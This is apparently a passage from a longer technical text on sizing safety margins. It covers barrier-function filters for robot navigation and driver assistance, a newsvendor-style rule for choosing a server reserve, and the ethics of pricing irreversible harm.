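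A better safe set can improve both safety and usefulness. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned barrier function in 100 simulated crowds at each of three densities. The robot reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians and 92% with 10, but only 82% with 15. These success rates were the highest of any method tested. The robot's paths and travel times were similar to those of the other methods, so it did not succeed more often by taking detours.

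These studies are hard to compare because the factory's density is an average over a hall of about 1,200 square metres, whereas the cafeteria's test area covered 20 square metres. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) says that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to denser crowds.

### Passages closed by a margin

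A margin can make a task impossible even when nobody else is present. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) simulated a robot that knows its own position only approximately. The worst-case approach enlarges every obstacle enough to cover the largest possible position error. If two obstacles are close together, the enlarged versions overlap and block the passage between them.

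The simulated robot is a 1-metre square, and the filter allows for its diagonal of 1.41 metres. The robot had to pass through openings 1.75 to 2.5 metres wide in one environment and cross a cluttered floor in the other. The thesis compares three filters by the clearance they needed beyond the diagonal.

| Filter | Clearance needed, openings | Clearance needed, clutter | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
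| Largest error assumed everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | no |
| Error estimated for each place | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | no |
| Fully adaptive margin | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | yes |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The adaptive filter had no collisions and reduced the clearance by about two thirds. In the first environment, 0.34 metres was also the spare room in the narrowest opening, so the robot might have fitted through a narrower one.

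The adaptive filter reduces its margin in three ways. It assumes smaller errors near the beacons that the robot uses to find its position. It calculates how sharply the terms in the barrier condition change near the robot instead of using the steepest change anywhere. And if the robot gets stuck near an obstacle, a supervisor program excludes the most extreme of these local changes. The supervisor also lowers the speed limit, which partly makes up for the smaller margin because a position error affects the barrier condition more at higher speeds. Tunable ISSf, by contrast, adds most of its margin near the edge of the safe set.

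The worst-case guarantee applies only when the supervisor ignores nothing. The position errors also follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, but the filter assumes they stay within three standard deviations. If that bound covers 99.7% of readings, a 35-second run with 50 readings a second will contain about five errors beyond it. The theorem therefore does not explain why the robot completed its runs without a collision.

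Better sensors may help more than a better filter. When van Dolderen raised the largest standard deviation of the position error from 0.1 to 0.15 metres, the robot got stuck even with the adaptive filter. It also got stuck at 0.2 metres, where that filter needed 0.65 metres of clearance.

### Filters that correct a driver

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied the loss of human control with 83 people in a racing simulator. Each participant drove a fast car around a model of the Silverstone circuit, with a slower car to overtake. They drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with whatever help their group received, and another five minutes without help. The groups had similar driving experience, and everyone knew they might receive help in the second session.

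In that session, 25 people drove without a filter. Another 29 had a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the car is about to reach a state from which it cannot recover, and then takes over the steering and pedals completely. The remaining 29 had a new filter based on the barrier condition

Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x)

Here V(x) is a safety value like ReGuard's, the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it is driven as safely as possible. Q(x, u) is that value if the car first takes the action u. With γ = 0.7, a step of a thirtieth of a second may use up at most 30% of the remaining value. The filter chooses an action that meets this condition and is close to the driver's own. A neural network learned both values from driving in the simulator, so the condition has no proven guarantee.

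The new filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%, but it changed the driver's commands less. The average size of the change was 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the new filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. The two groups did not differ significantly in safety. Drivers seem to mind frequent small corrections less than less frequent large ones, which is a good argument for a barrier condition that acts before the car reaches the edge of the safe set.

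Compared with no filter, the new filter clearly reduced how often drivers left the track and made them more satisfied. Oh and colleagues conclude that it did so without compromising agency or comfort, but the evidence for this is weaker. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of 25 and 29 people are too small to rule out a moderate loss.

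A filter may also impair drivers' performance after it is removed. In the third session, when everyone drove without help again, both groups that had used a filter became slower, while the unassisted group continued to improve. These differences were not significant either, but Oh and colleagues see them as a possible sign that drivers had come to rely on the filter. If so, the drivers lost some practice during their ten minutes of help, and a safety test that ends when the help ends would not detect the effect.

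Oh and colleagues deliberately did not train the new filter against a hostile opponent. A car alongside can always swerve and cause a collision, so a filter that guarded against this would never let the driver pull alongside, and overtaking would be impossible. They gave up the guarantee against collisions so that drivers could still overtake, and the filter did not reduce collisions significantly.

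### Choosing the size of the reserve

If the designer can put a price on both unused room and overruns, a simple rule gives the best reserve. Suppose that the agent on the server checks once a minute and can make a full correction each time. Let X be the load that the others add between two checks and R the reserve. Keeping one unit free for a minute costs c, and each unit of overrun costs k. The average cost per minute is then

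c·R + k·(average of X − R, counted as zero when X is below R)

One more unit of reserve always costs c. It saves k only if the others add more than R, which happens with probability P(X > R). The operator should therefore add room until the two are equal:

P(X > R) = c/k

In stock control, the same calculation is called the newsvendor rule. It gives the number of newspapers a shop should order when unsold copies are wasted and running out means lost sales.

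If a unit of overrun is 1,000 times as bad as a unit of reserve, the chance of an overrun should be one in 1,000. The reserve this requires depends on the tail of the distribution. The table gives it in standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, and as a multiple of the scale s for a power law, where the chance of exceeding r is (r/s)^(−p).

| Cost ratio c/k | Normal | Power law, p = 3 | Power law, p = 1.5 |
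|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 3.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 3.7 | 22 | 464 |

Suppose the others add 4 units a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 2. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, a normal distribution requires a reserve of about 10.2 units. A power law with s = 2 requires 20 units if p = 3 and 200 if p = 1.5. The 200-unit reserve is twice what the machine can hold, so the agent should stay off the server, and even an empty machine would be overloaded more often than the rule allows.

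A heavy tail also makes the remaining overruns cost more, even when the operator has chosen the best reserve. Under a power law with p above 1, they cost c·R/(p − 1) on average, which is half the cost of the reserve for p = 3 and twice its cost for p = 1.5. If p is 1 or less, the average overrun is infinite whatever the reserve, so the rule can't be used to choose one.

The formula assumes that costs are proportional to the size of the overrun. If the server crashes as soon as the load passes 100, every overrun costs the same. The operator should then add reserve until the probability density of X at R equals the cost of a unit of reserve divided by the cost of a crash. With the same normal distribution and a crash that costs as much as 1,000 units of reserve, the best reserve is 10.5 units, almost the same as before.

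The operator also needs evidence for the probability. By the rule for clean records, showing that the chance of an exceedance in any minute is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent minutes, or 50 hours, without one. A ratio of one to a million would require about 5.7 years of such minutes, so for very costly overruns the reserve depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

### Harm without an agreed price

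The rule needs a value for k, but there is no agreed value for irreversible harm. An overrun may only slow a server, which costs money, but it may also destroy the only copy of an archive or kill a pedestrian. Some people would refuse to trade a death against any amount of idle capacity. If k is infinite, the rule requires a reserve that the disturbance can never exceed, and where no such reserve exists, the operator must switch the system off. Averages are also a poor guide to harm that can happen only once, because savings on later quiet days do not restore what was lost.

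The usual reply is that people who refuse to choose a value of k still imply one when they set a finite reserve that a disturbance might exceed, and the rule can be solved for that value. A margin of two standard deviations, which van Dolderen gives as an example of the probabilistic approach, leaves a 2.3% chance that a normal disturbance will exceed it in a given direction. That margin would be right if a unit of overrun were 44 times as bad as a unit of margin. Lin and colleagues' margin of 0.49 metres for their four-legged robot, which about 1% of the errors exceed, implies a ratio of about 100. That seems low if an overrun means hitting someone, although not every prediction error leads to a collision.

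This reply convincingly shows that the operator has made a choice, and it lets other people see that choice and object to it. But it does not show that the implied price is right or that the operator is entitled to set it. The operator gains from a smaller reserve, while other people may suffer the overrun, as with the road users around the truck.

The tail also affects how much the disagreement matters. Suppose one person thinks a unit of overrun is 1,000 times as bad as a unit of reserve, and another thinks it is a million times as bad. With the normal distribution above, the first would keep 10.2 units free and the second 13.5, so they could easily settle on the larger figure. With the power law for p = 3, the first would keep 20 units free and the second 200, so no compromise on a 100-unit machine would satisfy the second.

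In the second case, changing the disturbance is better than arguing about the price. With the earlier token bucket in place, a reserve of 25 units prevents any overrun as long as the limiter works, so the size of the reserve no longer depends on k. The burden falls on the other users instead, whose jobs wait or fail when they exceed the limit. They can usually resubmit a delayed job later, and agreeing on a price for a delay is much easier than agreeing on one for a death or a lost archive.
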